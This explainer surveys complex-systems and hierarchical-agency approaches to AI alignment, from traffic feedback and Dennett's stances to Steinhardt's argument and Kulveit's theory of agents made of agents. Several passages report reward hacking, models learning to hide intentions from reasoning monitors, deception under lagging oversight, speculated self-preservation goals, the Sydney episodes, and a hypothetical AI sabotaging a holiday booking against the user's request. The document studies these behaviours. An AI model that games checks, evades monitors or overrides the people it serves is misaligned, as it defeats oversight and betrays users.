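# Complex-systems and hierarchical-agency approaches to AI alignment

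## What alignment usually means, and what a complex system is

AI alignment is the field that tries to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the aims people intend for them. Most alignment researchers study one AI system at a time and ask how its developers can get it to do what they want. A minority argue that a single system is the wrong unit of study, because the outcome depends on interactions among many systems and on agents that are themselves made up of agents, such as firms, states, human minds and groups of AI systems. Their proposals, called complex-systems and hierarchical-agency approaches, draw on biology, economics, neuroscience and the philosophy of mind.

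### One AI, one principal, one target

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave a common definition in a podcast interview with Filan (2021), under which an AI is "intent aligned" if it is trying to do what its operator wants it to do. The definition involves one AI system, one principal (the person or organisation for whom the system acts) and one target, which is whatever the principal wants. Christiano's stereotypical bad case is a system that works at cross purposes to humanity, for instance by filling the future with paperclips when people want human flourishing. Honest mistakes do not count as misalignment in this sense, so an assistant that buys apples because it wrongly believes its user wants them is still aligned. Other researchers use the word more broadly, for the whole task of getting good outcomes from advanced AI, and this difference in usage probably explains some of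 the disagreement over what to study.

Much of the theory behind the usual picture assumes an idealised agent, the expected utility maximiser. This agent has one probability distribution, which represents its beliefs about what will happen, and one utility function, which scores how good each outcome is. It picks the action with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability.

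Suppose a driverless taxi must take a passenger to a railway station. The motorway takes 20 minutes with probability 0.8 and, because of jams, 60 minutes with probability 0.2. The side streets always take 30 minutes. If utility is minus the travel time in minutes, the motorway scores 0.8 × (−20) + 0.2 × (−60) = −28 and the side streets score −30, so the taxi takes the motorway. But suppose the passenger's train leaves in 40 minutes and the passenger cares only about catching it. If catching the train has a utility of 1 and missing it 0, the motorway scores 0.8 and the side streets score 1, so the side streets are better. The beliefs are the same, and only the utility function differs. If a developer sets the taxi to save minutes when the passenger wants to catch a train, the passenger will miss one train in five. Alignment researchers worry about the same kind of mismatch in far more capable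 systems.

*Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) examines and rejects a popular argument that advanced AI will resemble this ideal. The argument is that an agent that does not maximise expected utility will accept some series of trades that ends in a certain loss, and that a highly capable system would avoid such losses. For example, an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a penny to swap A for C, another to swap C for B and another to swap B for A. It then has A again and is three pennies poorer. Whether or not the argument works, the maximiser remains a standard model, partly because its behaviour is easy to summarise as doing whatever best serves its goals, given its beliefs.

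### Complex systems: what happens after a new road

The taxi in the example treats the chance of a jam as fixed. If thousands of taxis run the same calculation, the chance is no longer fixed, because each taxi that picks the motorway makes a jam slightly more likely. The motorway is faster on average only while the chance of a jam is below 25 per cent, so taxis keep switching to it until the chance reaches about that level. If the city then widens the motorway and the chance drops to 5 per cent, more taxis leave the side streets. As long as enough taxis remain there to switch, the chance rises back to about 25 per cent.

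These taxis form a small complex adaptive system, a set of many interacting parts that adjust to one another and to their surroundings over time. The return of the jams is an example of emergence, which is behaviour of a whole that is hard to predict from its individual parts. An engineer who tested one taxi on the widened motorway would correctly measure a faster trip, but would be wrong to conclude that trips across the city would stay faster. The mechanism is a feedback loop, in which a system's output changes its own later behaviour. The taxis' choices produce traffic, which then changes their later choices.

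*The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion* (Duranton and Turner, 2011) looked for this effect in 228 US metropolitan areas, using data from 1983, 1993 and 2003. It found that ten per cent more lane kilometres of interstate highway (length multiplied by number of lanes) brings about ten per cent more driving on those highways, so the average lane ends up as busy as before. In the taxi example the extra vehicles come off the side streets, but in the American data little of the new traffic comes from other roads. Residents drive more, commercial traffic grows, and people move to cities that have plenty of roads. In the economic model behind this, people add trips until the last one is worth just what it takes to make, which is mostly time. New lanes make trips faster, so people add more until the balance returns.

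Measuring this was hard because planners create another loop. They build roads where they expect traffic, so traffic causes roads as well as the other way round. Planners are therefore part of the system too, and a study of drivers alone would leave them out. To separate the two effects, Duranton and Turner predicted each city's highways from old routes: those of explorers between 1835 and 1850, the main railway lines of 1898, and a preliminary plan of the interstate network. Recent traffic cannot have influenced any of these.

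Not everyone accepts that congestion returns in full. Anas (2025), in *Downs's Law Revisited*, objects that kilometres driven measure how much people use the roads, whereas congestion is a matter of delay. Anas works with a standard engineering formula for the time cost of a trip,

G = g × (1 + 0.15 × (T/K)⁴),

where g is the time the trip takes on an empty road, T is the number of trips and K is the road's capacity. Suppose capacity rises by 1 per cent. If travellers respond fairly strongly to time costs (a 1 per cent fall in the cost brings 0.5 per cent more trips), trips rise by 0.66 per cent and the time cost still falls by 1.35 per cent. If they respond a fifth as strongly, the time cost falls by 2.86 per cent. Anas also models people moving to the suburb that the new road serves, and the lower wages that follow when more workers arrive. In every version congestion rebounds, but never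 all the way.

Duranton and Turner used records of actual traffic but did not measure delay directly. Anas measures delay, but in models whose results depend on how strongly people are assumed to respond. Both sides agree that the loop exists but disagree about how much of the benefit it cancels. In complex systems, it is often easier to show that a feedback loop exists than to say how strong it is.

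The textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society* (Hendrycks, 2024) classes both AI systems and the societies that use them as complex systems. Hendrycks concludes that interventions in such systems often have unintended side effects, which researchers will miss if they examine each component in isolation. Scholars still disagree about how to define the study of complexity, but the loose definition above is enough for the road example.

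### When a company counts as an agent

It seems natural to call a driver an agent, but calling a company one takes more justification, which usually comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) asked how someone playing a chess computer could predict its moves, and described three strategies, which he called stances.

In the physical stance, the player predicts what the machine will do from its physical state and the laws of nature. This would work in principle but take far too much labour, and people mostly keep the physical stance for breakdowns, such as when a machine does not respond because it is not plugged in. In the design stance, the player ignores the physics and follows the program step by step, assuming every part works as designed. By 1971 the best chess computers were already too complicated for even the people who built them to predict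 this way. The player's best hope was the intentional stance, which means ascribing to the machine a goal, such as checkmate, and some information, such as the position on the board, then assuming it is rational and working out what the best move would be.

Dennett did not claim that the computer really has beliefs and desires. The prediction is the same whether one calls them beliefs and desires or "information-store and goal-specifications". He regarded the choice of stance as pragmatic, so a repairman can take the physical stance towards the same machine that an opponent treats as a rational player. The intentional stance assumes good design, so it gives wrong predictions wherever the system is badly designed.

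On this approach, an agent is a system whose behaviour one can usefully predict by ascribing beliefs and goals to it, so it need not have a single body or brain. Jan Kulveit, who leads a research group in Prague that works on hierarchical agency, told Filan in *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* that he applies the word to systems whose description from the intentional stance, in terms of beliefs and goals, is short and efficient. "The cat is chasing the mouse" is such a description, whereas a physical account of the same cat would be very long. Kulveit counts corporations and social movements as agents on the same grounds. If an airline cuts its fares on a route, an observer who assumes that a rival knows about the cut and wants to keep its passengers can predict that the rival will probably follow, without knowing who works in its pricing department.

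Some philosophers object that a group can adopt a position without believing anything. Their objection matters a good deal for questions about responsibility, but less here, because the prediction about the airline holds whether or not the airline has beliefs. Repeated failed predictions would count against calling the airline an agent. They might fail because its departments were working toward conflicting goals, in which case an observer would do better to treat each department as an agent.

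The airline is a superagent, meaning an agent composed of other agents. Its departments are the subagents that compose it. These labels are relative, so a department is also a superagent with respect to its own staff.

Alignment can involve more than one AI and one principal, because the principal may itself be a superagent, such as a company, that answers to someone else. An alignment interface is a boundary between two systems with different goals, such as a developer and an AI, or a government and a company. The taxi is at the end of a chain of these interfaces. Suppose its software does exactly what the taxi company wants, which is to finish trips quickly, while the city wants the motorway clear enough for ambulances. The misalignment is then between the city and the company, not between the company and its software. Better software may make the city's problem worse by helping the company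 pursue its own aim more effectively.

### Goals as predictions

Several of the researchers who work on superagents doubt that expected utility theory is the right mathematics for describing them, and look to active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which goals are firmly held predictions that the agent acts to make true. An expected utility maximiser keeps its beliefs and utilities separate, while active inference combines them in a single model that constantly predicts sensory input. When a prediction fails, the agent can revise it, which amounts to perceiving and learning, or act to change the world to fit it. In his conversation with Filan, Kulveit gives the example of a person who predicts holding a cup of tea, but whose hand is empty, and who removes the error by picking up the cup. Some predictions have to resist revision, or the agent would get used to whatever happened to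 it. Evolution has fixed the expectation of a normal body temperature, for example, so a person who gets cold puts on a sweater rather than learning to expect the cold. The two theories overlap mathematically. If the logarithm of each outcome's predicted probability is read as its utility, an active inference agent maximises expected utility, apart from the additional value it places on gaining information. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (2024) therefore presents expected utility theory as contained within active inference. Kulveit is more cautious. He considers the account of perception fairly uncontroversial among neuroscientists, the extension to action more disputed, and the mathematics unfinished.

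### Which unit to study

All of these ideas began outside AI alignment. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, described the mind as a collection of simpler agents in *The Society of Mind* (1986). The Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico, made complex adaptive systems a field of study, also in the 1980s.

Applying complex-systems ideas to alignment has become more pressing as companies put AI agents to work together. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues observe that most current safety methods assume a single powerful system. One of their examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers guide its training. They argue that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to do any task that humans routinely do, might first appear as a network of more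 limited agents. One agent might search for a company's filings, another extract the figures, another analyse the trend, and a coordinating agent write the report, although none of them could produce it alone. Such a group might also do harm that nobody could predict from testing its members. Tomašev and colleagues want safeguards for the network as well as for each agent. *Institutional AI* (2026) builds on their proposal and treats the whole system of interacting agents as what researchers should align.

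Researchers who study the usual unit do not generally deny that firms, governments and groups of AI systems matter. They think getting one very capable AI to pursue an intended goal is a separate and much harder problem, which work on institutions will not solve. Their critics expect the interfaces to affect one another so strongly that a solution developed for one in isolation may fail or do damage when combined with the others. The two sides therefore disagree about which unit alignment research should study and whether that choice changes what researchers find.

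## Neural networks as complex adaptive systems

A single AI system can also be a complex system. Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs that consist of many simple units (neurons) joined by connections of adjustable strength (weights). The weights start out random, and a training process, rather than the developers, adjusts them step by step until the network does well at some task. Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside argued in a series of essays in 2022 that trained networks have much in common with an ant colony or an economy, and Hendrycks later expanded the argument in the textbook. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley in whose laboratory Hendrycks had been a doctoral student, concluded in 2023 that attempts to control neural networks would tend to backfire, as they do in other complex systems, unless developers went beyond standard engineering.

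### Why complex systems resist control

Steinhardt's argument starts from emergence and feedback. Language models are networks that learn to predict the next word of a text. Large ones can also add three-digit numbers or translate text when smaller ones cannot, even though nobody trained them specifically for those tasks. Feedback occurs during training because the best value for one weight depends on all the others, which are changing too. It also occurs after release. If an AI writing assistant makes one style of prose easier to write, that style may spread and then enter the training data of the next model.

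Emergence and feedback together lead to four further difficulties. One is adaptivity, the tendency of a system to respond to attempts to change it. Hendrycks describes simulated agents that played hide-and-seek, rewarded only for staying out of sight or finding the others. The hiders learned to build forts out of boxes, until the seekers learned to climb in with ramps. The hiders then moved the ramps away and locked them in place. The seekers responded by using a locked ramp to climb onto a box and exploiting a quirk of the simulated physics to ride the box across the arena. A developer who closes one loophole in a training task may similarly face a series of new ones.

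Nonlinearity means that a small change in input can produce a large change in output. Hendrycks illustrates it with a standard model of an animal population,

xₙ₊₁ = r × xₙ × (1 − xₙ),

where xₙ is the population in generation n, as a fraction of the most its surroundings can support, and r is its rate of growth. There is feedback because a large population runs short of food and shrinks. With r = 3.2, populations that start at 0.40 and 0.41 both stand at 0.51 after ten generations. With r = 3.8, the same two populations stand at 0.39 and 0.93. The loop is the same in both cases, but above a value of about 3.57 it can magnify tiny differences until long-range prediction becomes impossible.

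The remaining two difficulties are self-organisation and redundancy. No one designs a particular part of a cat-recognition network to detect whiskers, so there is no obvious place to intervene. Networks also often learn the same function in several places, so a researcher who removes one copy may see no change in behaviour because the others still perform it.

Engineers usually make systems safer by making them reliable, dividing them into modules and adding backups. Steinhardt thinks all three fall short for complex adaptive systems. A government can test a campaign message on many audiences and send it through many channels, and still provoke a counterculture, because the audience changes in response. Modules contain failures only if they interact little, but the branches of the US government, which the constitution separates, have adapted to one another and found ways to extend their powers.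 Redundant safeguards help, and Hendrycks and Woodside list missing backups among the causes of accidents, but redundancy in the system people are trying to change makes it harder to change.

The argument against modularity is the weakest of these. As one critic pointed out, the American example does not show whether a government without separate branches would have behaved worse. There is also recent evidence that developers can create modules inside a network. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) addresses reward hacking, in which a model trained on rewards for its actions (reinforcement learning) earns high rewards in ways its developers did not intend. The usual remedy is to penalise behaviour that a monitor flags as suspicious. In the paper's experiments, penalties stopped the hacks that the monitor detected, but the model still learned those that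 the monitor missed. The proposed method uses the monitor only to decide which weights to update, so that the unwanted behaviour collects in chosen weights that developers can then remove. Because the monitor does not affect the reward, the model earns no extra reward by evading detection. Steinhardt's view that modularity is almost impossible in complex systems now looks too strong, at least for behaviours that a monitor can partly recognise.

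### Goals that nobody set

Steinhardt thinks complex systems are distinctively difficult because they develop goals of their own. An ant colony finds food and protects its nest even though each ant follows simple rules. During parts of the COVID-19 pandemic, people grew careless when cases fell and cautious when they rose, which kept the number of people each patient infected close to 1. An observer could have predicted this well by assuming that society had the goal of keeping that number at 1, although nobody had that goal. Because people adjusted their behavior in this way, many policies had surprisingly little effect.

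Self-preservation and growth are recurring goals in complex adaptive systems. Evolution favours them in living things, and most companies and bureaucracies also act to survive and expand. Neural networks do not reproduce, so the evolutionary explanation does not directly apply to them. Steinhardt instead relies on an older argument that staying unchanged and gaining power help achieve almost any other goal.

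Hendrycks adds two ways a network could acquire a goal. In the first, the network comes to value a means as an end. A teenager may start listening to a band to fit in with a group, then come to like the music for itself because listening regularly came before something rewarding. Reinforcement learning also strengthens whatever leads to reward, so an AI might come to value a condition that merely tends to precede success. In the second, the trained network is itself a kind of optimiser. A network trained on mazes might learn a general method of searching for routes to some target. Its developers would know only that pursuing this target gave good results during training, and many different targets could have done so.

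Steinhardt had little evidence for this in 2023. It included Sydney, a chatbot that tried to convince one user that the year was 2022 and urged a journalist to leave his wife. These episodes show a model pushing towards an outcome within a conversation, but they don't show a lasting goal of survival or growth. Steinhardt acknowledged that emergent goals and resistance to change were not yet common in neural networks, but expected them to arise.

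### Does gradually better oversight teach deception?

The most testable prediction in Steinhardt's advice to developers is about incentives. He advises them to avoid rewarding small steps towards bad behaviour, so that only a large change in the model's behaviour would bring a reward. A low dose of antibiotics leaves some bacteria alive to evolve resistance, so doctors should give well over the amount needed to kill them all. Similarly, a model that first faces error-prone human evaluators could learn to fool them, then improve its deception a little each time the evaluators improve. If oversight is good from the start, successful deception requires a large departure from the model's existing behaviour, which training might never produce because it changes the model in small steps.

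The closest test is *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025), which studied models that learn from human preferences. In this training, a reward model learns to imitate people's judgements and then scores the main model's answers. If training pushes the main model too far, its score keeps rising while the real quality of its answers falls, which is called overoptimisation. Companies respond by collecting new judgements and training a better reward model, then repeating the process. Wolf and colleagues ran four such rounds with reward models of 70 or 160 million weights, using a model with 7 billion weights in place of the human judges.

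In some runs they reset the main model to its starting point before each round, and in others they carried it forward. By the fourth round, a reset model had been trained against only the latest reward model, while a carried-forward model had been trained against all four in order, which is close to the contrast Steinhardt had in mind. The reset models did best. The carried-forward models overoptimised again in the second round, and their average true score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. This supports the prediction that early weak oversight does lasting damage. But the experiment measured overoptimisation in small models, and it provides no evidence that the carried-forward models were becoming better deceivers. Wolf and colleagues attribute these models' failure to a loss of variety in their answers, which limited what further training could achieve.

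In a more recent result that points the other way, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor alongside the agent it watched (*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*). The agent receives a reward R that depends only on the part of its work an evaluator can see. The monitor reads the full record and reports any deception. A fixed verifier then gives the report a score V, which is +c if the monitor correctly exposes deception, 0 if it correctly reports none and −c if it is wrong. The monitor's payoff is V and the agent's is R − λV, where λ sets the size of the penalty. Li and colleagues prove that if the penalty outweighs whatever the agent could gain by deceiving, every equilibrium has an honest agent and an accurate monitor. This holds even if the verifier makes mistakes, provided its average error stays below c/2, because a correct report scores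 at least c more than an incorrect one and errors below half that gap cannot reverse their order.

In tests on models with 4 to 8 billion weights, the method reduced deception by 26 per cent more than the strongest alternative on a role-playing task. So oversight that improved during training did not teach these models to deceive. This may be compatible with Steinhardt's result, because Li and colleagues update the monitor faster than the agent. Their monitor has nearly caught up before the agent changes again, whereas Steinhardt's evaluators lag behind the model. If so, whether the overseer stays ahead of the model matters more than how good it is at the start. Some of Steinhardt's readers worried that high-quality oversight will not exist once models are far more capable than their overseers. In this experiment, the gains persisted when the monitor was notably less capable than the agent,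 though the gap was small compared with the one those readers had in mind.

Good oversight from the start does not fully prevent reward hacking either. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions with either a weak or a strong AI checker throughout. The model with the weak checker peaked at step 200, while the one with the strong checker was still improving at the end. However, the strong checker continued to credit some answers that a panel of better judges rejected. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) used a task that allowed an exact check, and found that training with one over-generous checker led to lower true performance than training with the exact one in every repeated run.

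The kind of errors a checker makes may matter as much as the number. Researchers disagree about whether a faulty checker only slows learning or amplifies cheating. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) held the rate of wrongly accepted answers fixed and varied how many questions shared the same wrong answer. Training suppressed wrong answers that were accepted on few questions and amplified those accepted on many. A weak checker with scattered mistakes may therefore do little harm, while one with a single consistent blind spot creates the kind of slope that Steinhardt warned about.

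### The rest of the advice

Steinhardt also recommends making a model safe from the earliest stage of training rather than relying on later corrections. His advice follows from an old rule of thumb that complex systems that work have usually grown out of simpler ones that worked. *Complex Systems for AI Safety*, a summary of the textbook's argument, cautions that new properties can appear as a safe system grows, so a safe start makes safety more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Two findings indirectly support the advice. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) cites a finding that reinforcement learning can amplify hacks a model picked up in earlier training. Researchers who doubt that reinforcement learning creates new hacks have evidence that the wrong programs a model writes after this training were already among those it wrote before. On either view, the model's state before reinforcement learning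 matters a great deal, though neither finding shows that later correction must fail.

There is much less evidence on the other items. Steinhardt expects a varied population of models to be safer than many copies of one, because a model that acquires an unwanted goal can be stopped only by others that do not share it. Steinhardt also concedes that competition among models with different goals could make the group as a whole behave worse. No experiment seems to have compared how well mixed and uniform groups restrain a member with an unwanted goal. Nor does any experiment seem to have tested limited aims, the proposal to train models to stop pursuing many particular goals after a certain point, in the hope that they will learn to limit their aims in general. Financial regulators do something similar when they cap a bank's exposure to a risk.

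Steinhardt also recommends avoiding positive feedback loops, in which a change reinforces itself, especially those that rapidly increase a model's abilities or shift its goals. Hendrycks describes a societal loop in which AI systems make decisions faster than people can follow, so people hand over related decisions too, and the process becomes hard to reverse. There is no experimental test for a runaway loop of this kind, and a realistic one would be dangerous to run. Steinhardt's remaining advice is not to build some systems at all, a policy biologists already accept for certain engineered organisms. It rests on a judgement that no available safeguard would be good enough.

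### Objections

Some readers found the main thesis circular, because if "complex" partly means "hard to understand", complex systems are hard to control almost by definition. One reply is to use a definition that does not mention control. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) quotes the economist Herbert Simon, for whom a complex system has many parts that interact in a non-simple way, so that inferring the properties of the whole from those of the parts is not trivial. The thesis could then be false, since a system can be controllable even when it is hard to predict. For example, a thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees although nobody can predict the air currents in it.

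The objection still has some force, because Hendrycks accepts that complexity can lie in people's understanding of a system. Superconductivity, the flow of electricity without resistance, seemed complex until physicists explained it by treating pairs of electrons as the basic unit. Neural networks might similarly become simpler if researchers found the right units. Another critic objected to Hendrycks and Woodside's claim that analysing parts separately distorts a system. Adding up the parts as if they did not interact fails, but models of epidemics divide a population into groups, calculate step by step how the groups affect one another, and capture the nonlinear behaviour quite well.

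Critics also objected that each example describes a single failed intervention, whereas people who want to control something usually try again. This objection seems right for many reward hacks. In *Gaia2* (2026), a test environment for AI agents, an agent learned to defeat the original checker by filling its output with increasingly complex code, which overwhelmed the AI judge. The developers added one general check on style, and the hacking stopped. In experiments by Wolf and colleagues, repeated rounds brought the reward model closer to the true standard, although the gains shrank after the third round and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Hendrycks also recommends trial and error, arguing that theory alone cannot reveal how a complex system will fail.

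Trial and error works only if people notice the failures and survive them. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes cases in which developers used a monitor of models' written reasoning in training. The models learned to leave their intentions out of the reasoning and continued to cheat. In such cases, each correction makes the next failure harder to see, so trying again may not help.

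A third objection is that the other examples consist of agents, such as drivers, firms and animals, whereas neurons have no goals and do not adapt on their own behalf. Steinhardt answers that agency could arise at a level between the neuron and the whole network. The human brain is also made of neurons, and in obsessive-compulsive disorder part of its activity behaves as though it were protecting itself. Patients produce reasons for giving in to a compulsion and sometimes resist treatment. Steinhardt suggests that parts of an artificial network might do the same. This analogy shows that such subagents are possible, but not that any network contains one.

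The other half of the answer is more secure, because whatever happens inside a deployed network, it interacts with users, companies and other AI systems, which are agents that adapt. For example, users who want a chatbot to break its rules will look for new prompts each time its developer blocks an old one. But the complex system here is the network's surroundings, so this half gives less support to claims about the network itself.

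### Whether language models show emergence

The evidence for emergence in neural networks comes largely from abilities that appear as language models grow. Under the usual definition, which Jason Wei and colleagues gave in 2022, an ability is emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. In one example, a model with 6 billion weights got 1 per cent of three-digit additions right, one with 13 billion got 8 per cent, and one with 175 billion got 80 per cent.

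A later study found that some of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose an answer has three digits and counts as right only if all three are. If the three models, from smallest to largest, get each digit right with probability 0.22, 0.43 and 0.93, and the digits are independent, they get the whole answer right with probability 0.01, 0.08 and 0.80. Per doubling in size, single-digit accuracy rises slightly more slowly between the second and third models than between the first and second, but whole-answer accuracy rises about three times as fast. Other researchers doubt that scoring explains every case.

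Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), all affiliated with the Santa Fe Institute, use a definition of emergence from complexity science in *Large Language Models and Emergence*. A system shows emergence when it can be described in a new and much shorter way, using a few large-scale variables that predict its behaviour without the small-scale detail. Fluid dynamics, for example, describes water by properties such as its total mass and pressure, and can ignore the position of each molecule. Emergence in this sense doesn't have to be sudden. Nor is a sudden change enough, since a computer program may start working the moment a programmer adds its last line without showing emergence.

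On this view, test scores alone cannot show whether a language model's abilities are emergent, because training on vast amounts of text may in effect have programmed them in. Researchers have to look inside the network for large-scale variables that it uses. One possible example is the internal picture of the board that a model seemed to form after training only on lists of legal moves in the game Othello. However, another study described the supposed picture as a large collection of rules of thumb, and there was only weak evidence that the model relied on it to choose moves. Krakauer and colleagues conclude that the evidence for emergence in language models is provocative but incomplete.

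The looser usage is still common. Krakauer and colleagues observe that most of the roughly 100 papers in the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) equate emergence with sudden improvement. *Emergence* (2025), which traces the idea from physics to computer science, credits Wei and colleagues with making rigorous the comparison to a phase transition, such as water freezing. Both groups appeal to the physicist Philip Anderson's phrase "more is different". Wei and colleagues take it to mean that changes in quantity produce changes in the kind of behaviour, while Krakauer and colleagues take it to mean that new variables and laws apply at the larger scale.

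Steinhardt's argument relies mostly on the looser sense of emergence. If a large model can do things that tests on smaller ones gave no reason to expect, developers cannot rely on those tests, whether or not this is called emergence. Better scoring methods would weaken the argument to the extent that they made new abilities predictable. The stricter sense has almost the opposite implication for control. Krakauer and colleagues think emergence makes systems easier to control because people can work with a few large-scale variables, as when engineers build bridges without using quantum mechanics. By that standard, the hardest network to control would be one with no emergence, whose behaviour could not be described more simply than by its billions of weights.

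## Agents made of agents: the hierarchical agency programme

A system has hierarchical agency when it is useful to describe at least two of its levels as agents. For example, a company has aims, the people in it have their own, and each side tries to influence the other. In 2022, Kulveit's group at Charles University in Prague, Alignment of Complex Systems, set out to find a mathematical theory of hierarchical agency. Kulveit restated the case for such a theory in 2024.

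The effort is small. *Natural and artificial intelligence*, a page from the university's Center for Theoretical Study, lists six contributors, who draw on ecology, information theory, network theory and machine learning. *Aligning what?*, part of Shallow Review's survey of AI safety research, estimates that 5 to 10 people work full time on the wider cluster of related ideas, which includes Richard Ngo's theory of agents as coalitions.

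### What game theory leaves out

Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Suppose two airlines fly the same route. If both keep fares high, each earns 3 million a year, and if both cut fares, each earns 1 million. If only one cuts, it earns 4 million and the other earns nothing. Cutting pays better whatever the rival does (4 against 3, or 1 against 0), so both cut and earn less than if neither had. The same numbers could describe two people or two countries, but the analysis places the players on a single level and takes their goals as given.

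A company's relation to its employees doesn't fit this picture well. Suppose an employee earns 60,000 a year and a rival firm offers 65,000. The company could raise the salary to 66,000, which is an ordinary move in a game. It could also use away days and talk of being a family to make the employee loyal, so that staying feels worth an extra 10,000. The employee turns the offer down and is content. This was the right choice by the employee's new preferences, but by the old ones it cost 5,000 a year. Game theory can be applied to either set of preferences, but it doesn't determine which set to use, and here the company was trying to change them.

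In the interview with Filan, Kulveit gives a cult as an extreme case. The members approve of what they are doing, so in a model that gives each of them a utility function, they closely agree with the group. Yet an outsider may best predict their behaviour by treating them as slightly robotic people carrying out a strategy that benefits the cult. Intuitively, they have lost agency and the group, or superagent, has gained it. Members can also gain agency at the superagent's expense until it becomes weak or falls apart, and in a well-functioning family both the members and the family gain agency. Kulveit wants a "vertical game theory" that would make such statements precise, a project he calls a moonshot. He thinks the understanding of superagents is now in a similar state to the understanding of conflict before game theory, when people pieced it together from military strategy, gambling and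 ethics.

### Three requirements for a theory

*Hierarchical Agency* (2024), a post Kulveit wrote as a conversation with the AI model Claude, sets three requirements for a theory of agents made of agents. First, a superagent and its subagents must be the same type of mathematical object, so that the theory still works when a superagent such as a company becomes a subagent of a trade association. Kulveit calls such a theory scale-free. Second, the theory must be able to describe real situations, including conflict between levels and a superagent that gains agency at its subagents' expense. Third, its objects must represent intentions, including one level's goals for another. Cartesian frames, Scott Garrabrant's formalism for dividing a world into an agent and its environment, fail the third requirement because their objects have no goals.

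Social choice theory studies how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision, as in voting. Kulveit objects that its inputs are agents but its output is something else, such as a contract. Some versions do better by combining individual rankings into a collective ranking, but the result may not look much like an agent. If three committee members rank three options as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. These are the circular preferences that allowed a trader to take an agent's pennies. The theory represents goals well enough, but it models only how individuals influence the group, so it is hard to express a company's wish for more loyal staff. Kulveit and Hadshar, in *The self-unalignment problem* (2023), add that it usually assumes a shared picture of the world and has little room for limited reasoning or changing preferences.

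Mechanism design studies how to write rules, such as those of an auction, so that self-interested participants produce the result the designer wants. It handles incentives well and includes influence from above. But its upper level is a set of rules, and only its lower level contains agents. Claude raised this objection in the conversation, and Kulveit did not dispute it. Mechanism design also has trouble with loyalty, because a mechanism normally takes people's preferences as given and changes what they get for each action, so it can account for the pay rise but not the away days.

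Traders and prices influence each other in a market, and theorists have used markets to model a single reasoner. In logical induction, simple traders bet on whether mathematical statements are true, and the prices serve as the beliefs of the whole. In a related model that Filan raised, many small agents bid for control of the next action and collect the reward that follows. These models come fairly close to building an agent out of agents, but Kulveit mainly objects that they are not expressive enough. Their traders can only place bids or orders, whereas people also advise one another, strike side deals and sabotage themselves. Weak traders may also lose all influence, although the bidding model counters this by giving every agent an allowance.

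Kulveit prefers to start from active inference. It treats goals as predictions, so a company's wish for loyal staff could be a prediction that its staff are loyal, which the company acts to make true. In the versions closest to neuroscience, predictions also pass up and down between levels. Active inference therefore looks promising for describing intentions and for using the same type of object at every level. Whether it is expressive enough is unknown, because nobody seems to have worked through a case like the cult.

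A recent attempt to extend the theory to groups shows how much work remains. An agent's free energy is, roughly, the prediction error that it learns and acts to reduce. *Coalition Free Energy and Adaptive Precision in Multi-Agent Cooperation* (2026) also defines a free energy for the collective. If v(C) is the value of a coalition C, and P gives the probability of each coalition, the collective free energy is

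F(P) = −(average of v(C) under P) − H(P)/β,

where H(P) measures how spread out the probabilities are and β sets how strongly value counts against spread. F is lowest when each coalition's probability is proportional to exp(β × v(C)). Suppose two agents are worth 1 each alone and 3 together, so that cooperation adds 1. With β = 1, and if one of these three coalitions must form, the pair has a probability of 79 per cent and each agent alone has 11 per cent. The same kind of quantity now appears at both levels. However, an agent's probabilities concern hidden states of its world, while the collective's concern which coalition forms. The coalition does not obviously gain beliefs of its own, so this is not yet the scale-free theory Kulveit wants.

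### The self-unalignment problem

Conflict between levels also arises inside a single person. Under most definitions of alignment, an aligned AI does what a person, H, wants. In Kulveit and Hadshar's toy model, H consists of parts with different goals, a shared model of the world, and a rule that combines the parts' wishes into action. "What H wants" could then mean the output of the rule, what the parts want, or the output of a better rule that is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no change to its output would help one part without hurting another.

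Suppose H has a free Saturday and is made up of three parts, one that likes sport, one that likes art and one that likes company. Going to the gym, visiting a museum and having dinner with friends each give 3 points to the part that wants that activity and take 1 point from each of the other two because of the time and energy used.

| Plan for Saturday | Sport | Art | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 | 0 |
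| Gym only | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| Gym and museum | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Gym, museum and dinner | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under H's rule, the parts vote on each activity separately. Each activity loses two to one, so H stays at home. An AI that follows that result will keep the day free. An AI that looks for a Pareto improvement will book all three activities, the only plan that leaves every part better off than staying at home. An AI that tries to give each part what it wants gets three incompatible orders, since the sporty part, for example, wants only the gym. Its choice then depends on how it resolves the conflict. Each AI is aligned with H in some sense. By the Pareto standard, H is not aligned with itself, which is what Kulveit and Hadshar mean by self-unaligned.

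Overriding a person's own rule can go badly, even when it may look obviously right, as with booking all three activities. In one of Kulveit and Hadshar's examples, someone asks an AI to choose a holiday destination for a couple. The AI simulates years of the person's inner debate and concludes that only fear of living alone keeps the relationship going, so it books somewhere horrible to provoke a break-up. The AI may be right about what the person would conclude after long reflection, but it has not given them the holiday they asked for.

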